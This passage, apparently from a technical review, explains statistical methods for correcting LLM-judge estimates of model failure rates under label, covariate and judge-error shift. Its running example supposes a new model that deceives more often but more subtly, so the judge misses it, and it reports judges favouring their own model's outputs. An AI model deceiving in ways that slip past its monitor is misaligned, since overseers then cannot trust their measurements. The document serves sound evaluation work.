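Reusing old human labels is also useful under label shift. In this example, the 500 labels from the enriched sample give the same precision as about 400 new human labels without a judge, or about 220 new random ones with PPI++. An evaluator who measures the same model every week could reuse the old labels each time, as long as the judge's error rates don't change. But the weekly estimates would share a calibration error, so averaging them would not remove it.

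### What each method holds constant

Every method assumes that something measured in the labelled sample also holds in the target. Lee and colleagues set out these assumptions side by side. The last column gives the result of applying each method to the enriched sample, where the right answer is 0.10.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | The true rate, P(Y) | 0.30 |
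| Plain prediction-powered inference | The average of Y − Ŷ | 0.15 |
| Average human label for each judge label | P(Y given Ŷ) | 0.18 |
| Rogan–Gladen | P(Ŷ given Y) | 0.10 |

P(Y given Ŷ) is the chance that humans would call an answer deceptive, given the judge's label. P(Ŷ given Y) is the chance that the judge flags an answer, given the human label, so it gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Each probability has two values, one for each label it is conditioned on. In a random sample, all four values match those in the full set of answers, apart from sampling error. Otherwise, whether to use P(Y given Ŷ) or P(Ŷ given Y) depends on how the labelled sample was selected.

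P(Ŷ given Y) is likely to be the same in the labelled set and the target if the labelled answers were selected by their human labels and at random within each label. It may also stay the same if a model starts to deceive more or less often but in the same ways, for example when a product attracts more users who ask for help with fraud. This is much less likely when the labelled failures came from adversarial testing, since those failures may be easier to spot than ordinary ones. If the judge catches 95% of the labelled deceptions but only 80% of those in the target, the estimate falls from the correct 10% to 8.3%.

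Errors in the specificity matter more when failures are rare. If the labelled honest answers are unusually easy and put the specificity at 0.97 instead of 0.95, the estimate rises to 12.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem for online platforms. If high-risk posts with large audiences are harder for the judge to label, error rates from a convenience sample will miscorrect a metric that weights posts by audience.

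P(Y given Ŷ) is the same in the labeled sample and the target when someone selects answers by the judge's label and at random within each label. This is a natural way to find more failures. Suppose humans label 250 flagged answers and 250 passed ones, and find that about 160 of the flagged answers and 6 of the passed ones are deceptive. In this sample, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 0.97 and its specificity 0.73, because flagged answers make up half the sample but only 12.5% of the target. Rogan–Gladen then gives a deception rate of −21%. The correct calculation multiplies the deceptive share in each group by that group's share of the target: 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023 ≈ 0.10.

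The average of Y − Ŷ has no comparable sampling design. It equals θ(1 − J) − (1 − q0), so under label shift it stays constant only if J = 1, meaning the judge is perfect.

The evaluator can check for a shift without new human labels by comparing the judge's flag rates in the two sets. Here the rates are 27.5% and 12.5%, a gap far too large to come from random sampling. The gap shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause, since a judge whose error rates differ between models could also produce it.

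### Restricting the judge's error rates

Another approach estimates θ together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by finding the values that make all the observed labels most probable. Chen and colleagues show that this maximum-likelihood estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds the constraint that the two rates must stay within set ranges.

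Their theory covers the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at exact values. If the values are right, the variance equals the variance from the human labels alone, divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ². In the running example, this narrows the interval from ±0.0195 to ±0.006. If the values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. At a true rate of 10%, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

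In the running example, their formulas imply that fixing the false-alarm rate at an assumed value reduces the mean squared error only if that value is within about 0.8 points of the true 5%, even when the sensitivity is exactly right. The estimate of that rate from the 450 honest answers in the labelled sample has a standard error of 1 point, so outside knowledge would have to be quite precise to help.

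In practice, Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the labelled sample, using 75% credible intervals (ranges that contain the error rate with 75% probability, given the labels and a flat prior). The ranges narrow as labels are added. They add no outside information, but they stop the fit from producing error rates far from those in the labelled sample.

Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers on the SafeRLHF dataset, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The constraint reduced the mean squared error by only around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Applying it separately to outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. Some of that gain comes from the grouping, which lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence.

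These results concern the accuracy of the estimate, not the coverage of a confidence interval, and the theory does not apply to ranges estimated from the same labels as θ. The likelihood also assumes that the true rate is the same in both sets. An evaluator with an enriched sample would have to drop that assumption and use the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, as Rogan–Gladen does.

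## Doubly robust estimation from an unrepresentative human sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the labelled sample contains too many failures, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. These rates often change when the sample has the wrong mix of prompts or raters, because a judge makes more errors on some kinds of answer than on others. Doubly robust estimation corrects for these differences using recorded features of the answers and raters, such as the type of prompt.

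Suppose the evaluator's target is now 90% ordinary prompts and 10% adversarial ones. The model fails on 2% of the ordinary prompts and 40% of the adversarial ones, so the true rate is

θ = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058.

Her 500 human labels come from an earlier project that covered ordinary and adversarial prompts equally, and their average is 0.21. Plain prediction-powered inference with the running example's judge gives 0.096. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer if the judge's error rates are the same on both kinds of prompt. But if the judge's specificity is 0.97 on ordinary prompts and 0.80 on adversarial ones, Rogan–Gladen gives −0.014. This is because the labelled sample has so many adversarial prompts that the judge's specificity on it is only 0.905, compared with 0.959 on the target.

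### Wrong prompts, wrong raters and skipped items

This is covariate shift, and it can affect raters as well as prompts. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, so their average safety rating may differ from the average these users would give.

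A representative sample can also become biased because raters skip some items. Missing ratings are common in two public datasets of chatbot ratings. In DICES, the researchers excluded 19 of 123 raters (15.4%) for failing attention checks. In PRISM, 104 of 1,500 people (6.9%) filled in the background survey but never rated anything.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, measured which items raters skip. Ten physicians marked AI answers to medical questions and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The best model they marked, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 75.9% of the time on the easiest questions and 47.3% on the hardest, so labels were missing more often on the questions it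 was more likely to get wrong.

On an equal mix of the two groups, the model's accuracy would be 61.6%. The average of the completed ratings would be only slightly higher, 62.5%, at the median abstention rates, but it would rise to 65.0% at the upper-quartile rates of 4.1% and 41.3%. Most of the AI judges in the study almost never abstained, so an evaluator usually has a judge label even where the human label is missing.

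### Weighting the labels

The simplest correction gives more weight to the kinds of answer that the labelled sample lacks. The density ratio is the share of the target with given features divided by the share of the labelled sample with those features. In the example it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for ordinary prompts and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for adversarial ones. Weighting each human label by this ratio gives

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.058.

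*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this method, called importance weighting, to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

When raters skip items, the evaluator needs the propensity, which is the probability that a rater completes an item with given features. Suppose she sends her raters a random sample of the target, and they finish all the ordinary items but only half of the adversarial ones. The average of the completed labels is 0.040, which is too low. Inverse-probability weighting divides each completed label by its propensity, so each adversarial label counts twice, once for itself and once for a missing one.

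If both problems occur together, the weight is the density ratio divided by the propensity. If half the items sent to the raters were adversarial and the raters skipped items in the same pattern as before, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The evaluator then divides the weighted sum by the number of items she sent out, including the skipped ones, and again gets 0.058.

Weighting needs no judge, but it fails if the weights are wrong. An evaluator could instead train a model to predict human labels from the judge's label and other features, then average its predictions over the target, but this fails if the predictions are wrong.

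### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator uses both the predictions and the weights, and it is correct if either is right. Let X stand for everything recorded about an answer: its prompt, its text, the judge's label and the rater's characteristics. Let g(X) be the predicted human label and w(X) the weight. If raters skip nothing, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of g(X) over N) + (average of w(X) × (Y − g(X)) over n).

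The first average is the predicted failure rate on the target, and the second is a reweighted rectifier. Setting g(X) = Ŷ and every weight to 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference.

To see why one correct part is enough, write g\*(X) for the true failure rate among answers with features X, and w\*(X) for the correct weight. The predictions are too low by the target average of g\* − g, which equals the average of w\*(g\* − g) over the labelled distribution. The second term of the estimator adds the average of w(g\* − g) instead. The bias is therefore

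average of (w − w\*)(g\* − g) over the labelled distribution.

The first factor is zero everywhere if the weights are right, and the second is zero everywhere if the predictions are right. The first three rows below show this for the example.

| Predicted rates (ordinary, adversarial) | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.40 (right) | 1, 1 (wrong) | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
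| 0.10, 0.10 (wrong) | 1.8, 0.2 (right) | 0.100 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
| 0.10, 0.10 (wrong) | 1, 1 (wrong) | 0.100 | +0.110 | 0.210 |
| 0.03, 0.50 (slightly wrong) | 1.76, 0.24 (slightly wrong) | 0.077 | −0.021 | 0.056 |

With a constant prediction and equal weights, the estimator simply returns the raw average of the human labels.

In practice both parts are usually somewhat wrong, as in the last row. There the weights alone give 0.066 and the predictions alone give 0.077, but the combined estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the truth because its bias is the product of two small errors. Combining them doesn't always help. With predictions of 0.03 and 0.35 and weights of 1.6 and 0.4, the predictions alone give 0.062 because their errors happen to cancel, and the combined estimate is slightly worse at 0.064.

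### Origins in missing-data statistics

Statisticians developed the doubly robust estimator in the 1990s for studies with incomplete records. The same theory applies here because an answer that no human has rated is a record with a missing outcome. Prediction-powered inference requires outcomes to be missing completely at random, meaning that every outcome has the same chance of being missing. A doubly robust estimator requires only that they be missing at random, meaning that this chance depends only on recorded features.

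Song and colleagues trace the formula to a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao on regression with partly missing data. The name "doubly robust" appears in the title of a 2005 paper by Bang and Robins. In *Comment* (2007), a response to an article on double robustness by Kang and Schafer, Tsiatis and Davidian describe two schools in the study of missing data, one based on likelihoods and the other on weighting. They remark that double robustness was still causing confusion and disagreement.

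Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledged the 1994 paper when they introduced prediction-powered inference, but their method gives every answer the same probability of being labelled. Song and colleagues explain that the method is therefore not doubly robust, even though its formula is a special case of a doubly robust one. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), which introduced RePPI, also builds on the 1994 paper but still assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution.

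Several newer variants restore double robustness. According to Song and colleagues, some require the evaluator to know each answer's chance of being labelled, and others let her estimate it.

### Estimating the weights

An evaluator who designed the sample knows the weights. Otherwise, she can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish labelled answers from target ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each labelled item by the odds that an item with its features would be unlabelled. The example has 18,000 unlabelled ordinary prompts and 250 labelled ones, so the odds are 72 to 1. For adversarial prompts, the odds are 2,000 to 250, or 8 to 1. Dividing both by the overall odds, N/n = 40, gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2.

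Free text doesn't come in groups that can be counted, so Guerdan and colleagues convert each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress it to 15 numbers. Estimating the density ratio and the propensity separately and then dividing one by the other would compound the errors in the two estimates. For example, if the true propensity is 0.10 and the model estimates 0.05, the weight is twice as large as it should be.

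Their preferred method learns the combined weight directly, by choosing the function w that minimises the Riesz loss:

(average of w² over the items sent to raters, counting skipped items as zero) − 2 × (average of w over the target).

For ordinary prompts, which are half of the sample and 90% of the target, this is 0.5w² − 1.8w, which is smallest at w = 1.8. For adversarial prompts, half of which raters skip, it is 0.25w² − 0.2w, which is smallest at w = 0.4. These are the same weights as in the earlier calculation, but finding them this way doesn't require dividing by an estimated propensity.

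To avoid overfitting, Guerdan and colleagues cross-fit both the prediction model and the weights, splitting the labelled sample into five parts.

Their theorem guarantees a valid confidence interval only if both models approach the truth as the data grow and the product of the models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√N. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than N to the power −1/4. This guarantee is weaker than "either one may be wrong" implies. The theorem doesn't cover a constant prediction of 0.10, which never approaches the truth, although the estimate still converges to the right value if the weights converge to theirs.

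### Large weights and wide intervals

Correct weights can still produce an imprecise estimate. For fixed g and w, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(g(X))/N + Var(w(X)(Y − g(X)))/n.

The variance depends on the squared weights, so a few large weights can dominate it. In the example, with correct predictions and weights, the 95% interval is ±1.7 percentage points. If 95% of the labelled prompts were adversarial, as they might be after a red-teaming exercise, the weight on ordinary prompts would rise to 18 and the interval would widen to ±5.0 points around a true rate of 5.8%.

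The effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives a rough warning. It is about 305 for the half-and-half sample and 31 for the red-teaming sample. The red-teaming sample contains only 25 ordinary prompts, and in six out of ten such samples the model would fail on none of them, so even the ±5.0 is unreliable. If the sample contained no ordinary prompts, there would be nothing to reweight, and the estimate would depend entirely on the outcome model's predictions for prompts unlike any it had seen.

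A common compromise is to raise every density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls large and small weights towards 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a trade-off in which smaller powers reduce the variance but correct less of the shift. In the example, taking square roots and rescaling to an average of 1 changes the weights from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.5 and 0.5. The weighted average of the human labels is then 0.115, still twice the true rate.

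### Tests on chatbot ratings

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets in which they knew the true average and could control the bias. One is entirely synthetic. Another uses 1,000 real conversations from PRISM. GPT-5 rated their helpfulness from 1 to 100 while playing people of different ages, races and education levels, so these ratings only stand in for human labels. The third uses 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 safety ratings by real people on a scale from 1 to 4.

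In the labelled PRISM conversations, users were prompted to raise controversial topics, while users in the target conversations had no such guidance. In DICES, each labelled conversation involved one type of harm, while the target conversations involved several. The raters also differed, with about 65% holding a college degree in the labelled sample and 38% in the target, which matched US census figures.

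The researchers varied the size of these differences and the share of ratings that were missing. They measured the shift between the two sets with the Sinkhorn distance, which is how far the data points of one set would have to move to match the other. In their standard setting for PRISM and DICES, 4% of ratings were missing and the Sinkhorn distance was about 1.5 above its level without a shift.

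They also varied the quality of the judge. Most tests used an artificial judge, which they made by adding noise and a constant bias to the true ratings. Its scores typically had a correlation of 0.6 with the true ratings. The table gives the average coverage of the 95% intervals across all these conditions, with 40 trials per condition.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the labelled ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
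| Weights only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Predictions only | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two separate models for the weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ does badly here because the tests violate its assumptions, not because it handles the judge poorly. A surprisingly small bias was enough to make it fail. The average of the labelled PRISM ratings was off by 1.3 points out of 100, and PPI++ reduced this error to 1.0. But its interval was only about ±0.5, so it never contained the true value. The doubly robust estimate was off by 0.46, with an interval of ±0.84.

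Results from using weights or predictions alone show that combining them matters. On PRISM, weighting alone was off by 25 points, probably because an error in the overall size of the weights scales the entire rating. In the doubly robust estimator, the same error scales only the part of the rating that the predictions don't explain.

On DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings, even the best method's coverage was below 95%. Guerdan and colleagues write that they chose a weaker model for these tests partly because it improved coverage. An evaluator could not choose a model on that basis, because she wouldn't know the true value. The 86% may therefore be optimistic for a new dataset.

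In the synthetic data, the other methods' coverage rose as more raters dropped out, because the raters who remained happened to resemble the target. This did not happen on PRISM or DICES.

In another test on DICES, four language models acted as judges by role-playing raters with given characteristics. The doubly robust intervals had much better coverage than RePPI's with all four judges. Coverage was better when the judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the human ratings. These correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5.

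### What has to stay the same

The method relies on the assumption that the relationship between the recorded features and human labels is the same in the labelled sample and the target, which Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift". *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) makes the same assumption in its own doubly robust method.

The premise can fail when the features are too coarse. Suppose the evaluator records only whether a prompt is ordinary or adversarial. Experts wrote the adversarial prompts in her labelled sample, and the model fails on 40% of them. It fails on only 20% of the cruder attacks that ordinary users write. The true failure rate is then 0.038, but she still estimates 0.058, however many labels she collects.

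Among items with the same features, skipping must also be unrelated to the human label. If raters skip half of the failures on adversarial prompts but none of the successes, the failure rate among the completed adversarial labels is 25% instead of 40%. The estimate will then be 0.043 instead of 0.058, even if the predictions and weights both fit the recorded data perfectly. To look for evidence of such skipping, the evaluator could ask raters why they skipped an item or pay a second group to label a random sample of the skipped items.

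Recording more features makes both conditions more plausible, but it also makes it harder to find labelled answers that resemble each target answer. This conflict is worst when the human labels are for an older model's answers. If the features describe only the prompt, the premise fails whenever the new model answers the same prompts better or worse than the older one. Including the full text of the answer makes the premise reasonable, since a person should give the same text the same label whichever model wrote it, but two models seldom write the same text.

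### Reweighting an older model's answers

*Causal Judge Evaluation*, a December 2025 paper by Landesberg and Narayan, tested whether reweighting can work across models. They tried to estimate the quality of four other systems from Llama 3.3 70B's logged answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The four systems were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful system.

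The weight on a logged answer is the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. Each probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), so small differences compound. If the new model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the old one does, a 200-token answer gets a weight of more than 17,000.

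For the three systems that were not copies, the raw weights reduced the effective sample size to between 0.4% and 0.7% of the logged answers, or about 20 to 35 answers. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised it to between 82% and 95%. The smoothed estimates still put only 47% of pairs of systems in the right order, no better than chance, although they had expected smoothing to solve the problem. Smoothing makes the weights nearly equal, so the estimate for every new system is roughly the old model's average.

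The old model's answers often differed from those the new systems typically give. For each new system, Landesberg and Narayan defined a region of typical answers that contained 90% of the system's output. For the three systems that were not copies of the old model, only 19% to 49% of the old model's answers fell in that region. They calculate that this gap makes the standard error 24 to 61 times larger, and that no adjustment of the weights can remove it.

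However, new answers are easy to generate, so an evaluator rarely has to rely on old ones. Landesberg and Narayan also had each system answer the prompts again and scored the new answers with a calibrated judge, a small model whose scores they had mapped to the average reference label for answers with that score and length. This put 94.4% of pairs in the right order. A doubly robust estimator that combined the new answers with the reweighted old ones reached 94.1%, but its interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the truth, was more than twice as bad (0.140 against 0.057). Nearly all of its accuracy came from the judge's predictions, and the weights mostly added noise.

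Poor overlap may not be the only cause. The effective sample size for the copy of the old model should have been near 100% before smoothing, but it was 26%, so the probabilities were also unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot separate this problem from poor overlap. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let users compute the probability of a given answer for their chat models, so evaluators cannot use this kind of weighting for many of the systems they care about.

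The reference labels in this benchmark came from GPT-5, not from humans, and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, from the same developer. Reweighting would probably fail with human labels too, because its failure comes from the probabilities of the text. The calibrated judge might do less well against human labels, since two models from one company may share errors that human raters would catch. The calibration must also hold for each new system, and it failed for the unhelpful one.

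These results count against reweighting text from one model to another, but not against doubly robust estimation for prompts and raters. An evaluator can have a new model answer her labelled prompts, but she then needs human labels for the new answers. If she uses her existing raters and they are younger than the model's users or skip the hardest items, she can still use the weights to correct for that.

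## When the judge errs differently on a new model

Human labels for every new model are expensive, so an evaluator may reuse her 500 labelled answers from the old model and run only the judge on the new one. This works if the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the rates differ, which is called judge-error shift, a correction based on the old labels will not match the judge's errors on the new model.

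Suppose the new model deceives in 20% of its answers, twice the old rate, but more subtly, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Its specificity stays at 0.95. The judge flags

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12,

or 12.0% of answers, slightly less than the 12.5% it flagged before. The old rectifier subtracts 2.5 points and gives 0.095. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.093. Both estimates are below the old model's 10%, so they show a small improvement although the true rate has doubled. Their 95% intervals run from about 7.2% to 11.8% and from 6.5% to 12.2%. A careful evaluator would put the fall in flags down to sampling noise and report that nothing had changed, which is also badly wrong.

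Reweighting the old labels does not help. If both models answered the same prompts, weights based on the prompts all equal 1 and give the old human average of 0.10. Weights based on the judge's labels give 0.097. Weights based on the full text of the answers also fail, because the old sample contains few deceptions as subtle as the new model's, which leaves almost nothing to upweight.

### Two worlds with the same judge data

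Collecting more judge labels would not reveal the problem either. The table compares two scenarios in which the judge scores 20,000 answers from the new model. Its error rates are unchanged in the first, and it misses most of the deceptions in the second.

| | Unchanged judge errors | Subtler deception |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flags | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Answers the judge passes | 17,600 | 17,600 |
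| Deceptive answers among the flagged | about 1,490 | 1,600 |
| Deceptive answers among the passed | about 370 | 2,400 |
| True rate | 9.3% | 20% |

The evaluator sees only the top two rows, which are identical. The difference is in how humans would judge the answers that no human has read.

The flag rate gives her one equation, θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = 0.12, with three unknowns. Even if she somehow knew that the specificity was still 0.95, the equation would only tie the other two together:

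q1 = 0.05 + 0.07/θ.

Every true rate from 7.4% (with perfect sensitivity) to 100% (with a sensitivity of 0.12) fits the data. She can narrow this range only with outside knowledge. For example, if she could justify assuming that the judge catches at least 60% of deceptions, the true rate could be no higher than 12.7%. Judge confidence scores or a second judge would give her more equations but also more unknowns, because those scores or verdicts could also relate differently to the truth on the new model.

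*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this argument for the case where we have labelled examples from one distribution but only unlabelled examples from another. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can estimate its accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the shift determine how the unseen labels depend on the inputs. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

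*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. It constructs two versions of the new distribution that require different cutoffs for including a label but can't be told apart even with unlimited unlabelled data. The versions differ only in one region of the inputs, where a certain label occurs in one version and not in the other. In the running example, that region could be the polished answers that the judge passes, which humans would call honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The theorem concerns lists of labels, not averages, but the same construction changes the average too.

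Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out success under a narrower assumption, such as covariate shift, label shift, or a limit on how far the two distributions can differ. But it is hard for the evaluator to choose an assumption, because a flag rate of 12.0% is consistent with a true rate of 9.3% under label shift, 9.7% under covariate shift in the judge's labels, and 20% under judge-error shift.

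### Sharing one calibration between models

Reusing one model's labels to correct the judge's scores for another is called shared calibration. Fiedler derives the bias it causes in the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Write Δq1 and Δq0 for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus those on the old one, θ for the new model's true rate, and J for Youden's J on the old model. In large samples the bias is

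[θΔq1 − (1 − θ)Δq0]/J.

In the running example this is 0.20 × (−0.40)/0.75 = −0.107, which is the gap between 0.093 and 0.20. Because of the division by J, the same change in the judge's error rates shifts the estimate much more when the judge is weak. At a true rate of 20%, a drop of 0.10 in sensitivity lowers the estimate by 2.7 points if J is 0.75 but by 10 points if J is 0.20.

When the evaluator subtracts one model's estimate from the other's, the specificity cancels and the estimated difference is simply

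(new flag rate − old flag rate)/J.

For any judge better than chance, this has the same sign as the raw difference in flags. If the judge puts two models in the wrong order, shared calibration therefore keeps that order and makes the difference between them larger.

Fiedler found an example in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. He took the true labels from the answer key instead of human raters. He treated Qwen as the older model with existing labels and used a random third of the questions for calibration.

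Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table gives the estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
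| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, own labels, half as many per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, own labels, all of them | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemma. Shared calibration made Qwen's false lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals still excluded zero. Both judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers (98.8% and 97.5%) but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With Mistral Large, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma, and the bias formula predicts an error of −28 points, close to the −26.6 that Fiedler observed.

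Giving each model its own labels removed the confident wrong answer. Rogan–Gladen then produced intervals too wide to use, as it does whenever J is near zero. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. All four intervals depend on the same random split of the questions, so the misses are not independent, and an unlucky split may partly explain them. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions.

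Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference ΔJ and its interval. In biology this gives a clear warning, because both intervals for ΔJ are far from zero. In mathematics it gave no warning, because both intervals included zero, but shared calibration still produced a large error. The two models were nearly tied, with Gemma truly ahead by 0.3 points. Shared calibration put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both estimates excluded zero. PPI++ with each model's own labels put the difference within a point of zero.

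Shared calibration can be biased even when ΔJ is zero, because the bias depends on the two error rates separately. Suppose the judge in the running example flags the new model more readily, so that its sensitivity rises to 0.85 and its specificity falls to 0.90. J is still 0.75, but Rogan–Gladen with the shared calibration now gives 16.7% when the true rate is 10%. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across the two models, which requires human labels on both. Fiedler notes that this uses up part of the saving that made shared calibration attractive.

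### Auditing each new model

A cheaper plan is to label a small random sample of the new model's answers and test whether the old correction still holds. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan build their method around such a test. For each new system, they collect some fresh reference labels and compute the mean residual, which is the average of the label minus the calibrated judge's prediction. The mean residual over all of the system's answers equals the error in the system's estimated average score, so if it is zero, the old correction gives the right average for that system.

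Landesberg and Narayan applied the test to the four systems from their reweighting experiment, each at a significance level of 0.0125 to account for running four tests. The calibration learned on Llama 3.3 70B held for three of them. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful system, whose mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the judge's corrected scores made it look far better than it was. It would have ranked last either way. They advise against reporting an absolute score for a system that fails the test. Adding the mean residual to the estimate would fix the average, but they prefer to recalibrate on the system's own labels.

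This was an easy case for the test because the shift was very large and deliberate. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the test showed that the cheap judge's scores no longer matched GPT-5's, but it didn't compare them with human opinion.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator has humans label 100 random answers from the new model. On average, they find 20 deceptive answers, and the judge flags 8 of these along with 4 honest ones. The average of Y − Ŷ is then 0.20 − 0.12 = +0.08, which is 0.105 above the old rectifier of −0.025. The standard error of the new average is 0.039, so the difference is about 2.7 standard errors (2.6 after allowing for the uncertainty in the old rectifier). This is strong evidence that the old correction does not apply to the new model.

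Because the observed discrepancy varies from one sample of 100 labels to the next, an audit at the usual 5% significance level would detect this doubling of the true rate only about three times in four. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system. With 50 labels, the audit would detect the change less than half the time, and with 200, about 94% of the time. Auditing four models with 100 labels each, at their stricter significance level, would reduce the chance of detecting it to about one in two.

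### What a passed audit leaves open

A model may pass the audit only because the sample was too small to detect a change in the judge's errors. Suppose 100 fresh labels show no discrepancy on a model whose corrected rate is 10%. The 95% interval around that discrepancy is about ±5.4 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 15%. Reporting the usual ±2.3 points would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. More fresh labels cannot reduce the uncertainty below ±2.2 points, because the old rectifier was estimated from only 500 labels. Long before reaching that limit, the evaluator would do better to discard the old labels and estimate the rate from the new ones.

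She can do this even after the audit fails. With the judge's scores given their best weight, the 100 human labels in the example give an estimate centred on the true 20%, with an interval of about ±7 points. That interval is wide, but it excludes the 9.5% from the old correction. The judge narrows it only slightly, since the human labels alone would give ±7.8 points.

The audit also tests only the judge's average error. Suppose the judge's sensitivity on the new model is 0.40 and its specificity has fallen to 0.82. At a true rate of 20%, the extra false alarms nearly offset the extra misses, and the judge overstates the rate by 2.4 points, close to the old 2.5. The audit passes, and the corrected overall rate is right. But on a topic where only 2% of answers are deceptive, this judge flags 18%, and the old correction lowers that only to 16%. Landesberg and Narayan recognise this limit and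 suggest checking residuals separately within ten bands of the judge's score. Each band then has a tenth of the labels, so each check is much less likely to detect an error.

Passing an audit on one model doesn't mean the judge would pass on the next model, on a different mix of prompts, or on the same model after more training. How often an evaluator needs a new audit depends on what makes the judge's errors change.

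### Style and self-preference

A judge can be more lenient towards one model's answers than another's because of how the answers are written or because the judge is a version of the model that wrote them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where a program can check the answer. They split each task into requirements, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test, and asked 12 models to judge whether answers met them. They then counted how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met. If a failure counts as the positive case, this is the judge's miss rate, 1 − q1, measured separately for each model it grades.

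On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, though the interval for Qwen's ratio included 1. GPT-5's ratio is large partly because it rarely missed failures in other models' code. It was the most accurate judge, agreeing with the software tests on 97% of verdicts. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

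Even a moderate ratio affects the estimates. If the judge in the running example missed deceptions 50% more often in its own model's answers, its sensitivity would be 0.70 instead of 0.80. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would then give an estimate of 8.7% when the true rate is 10%.

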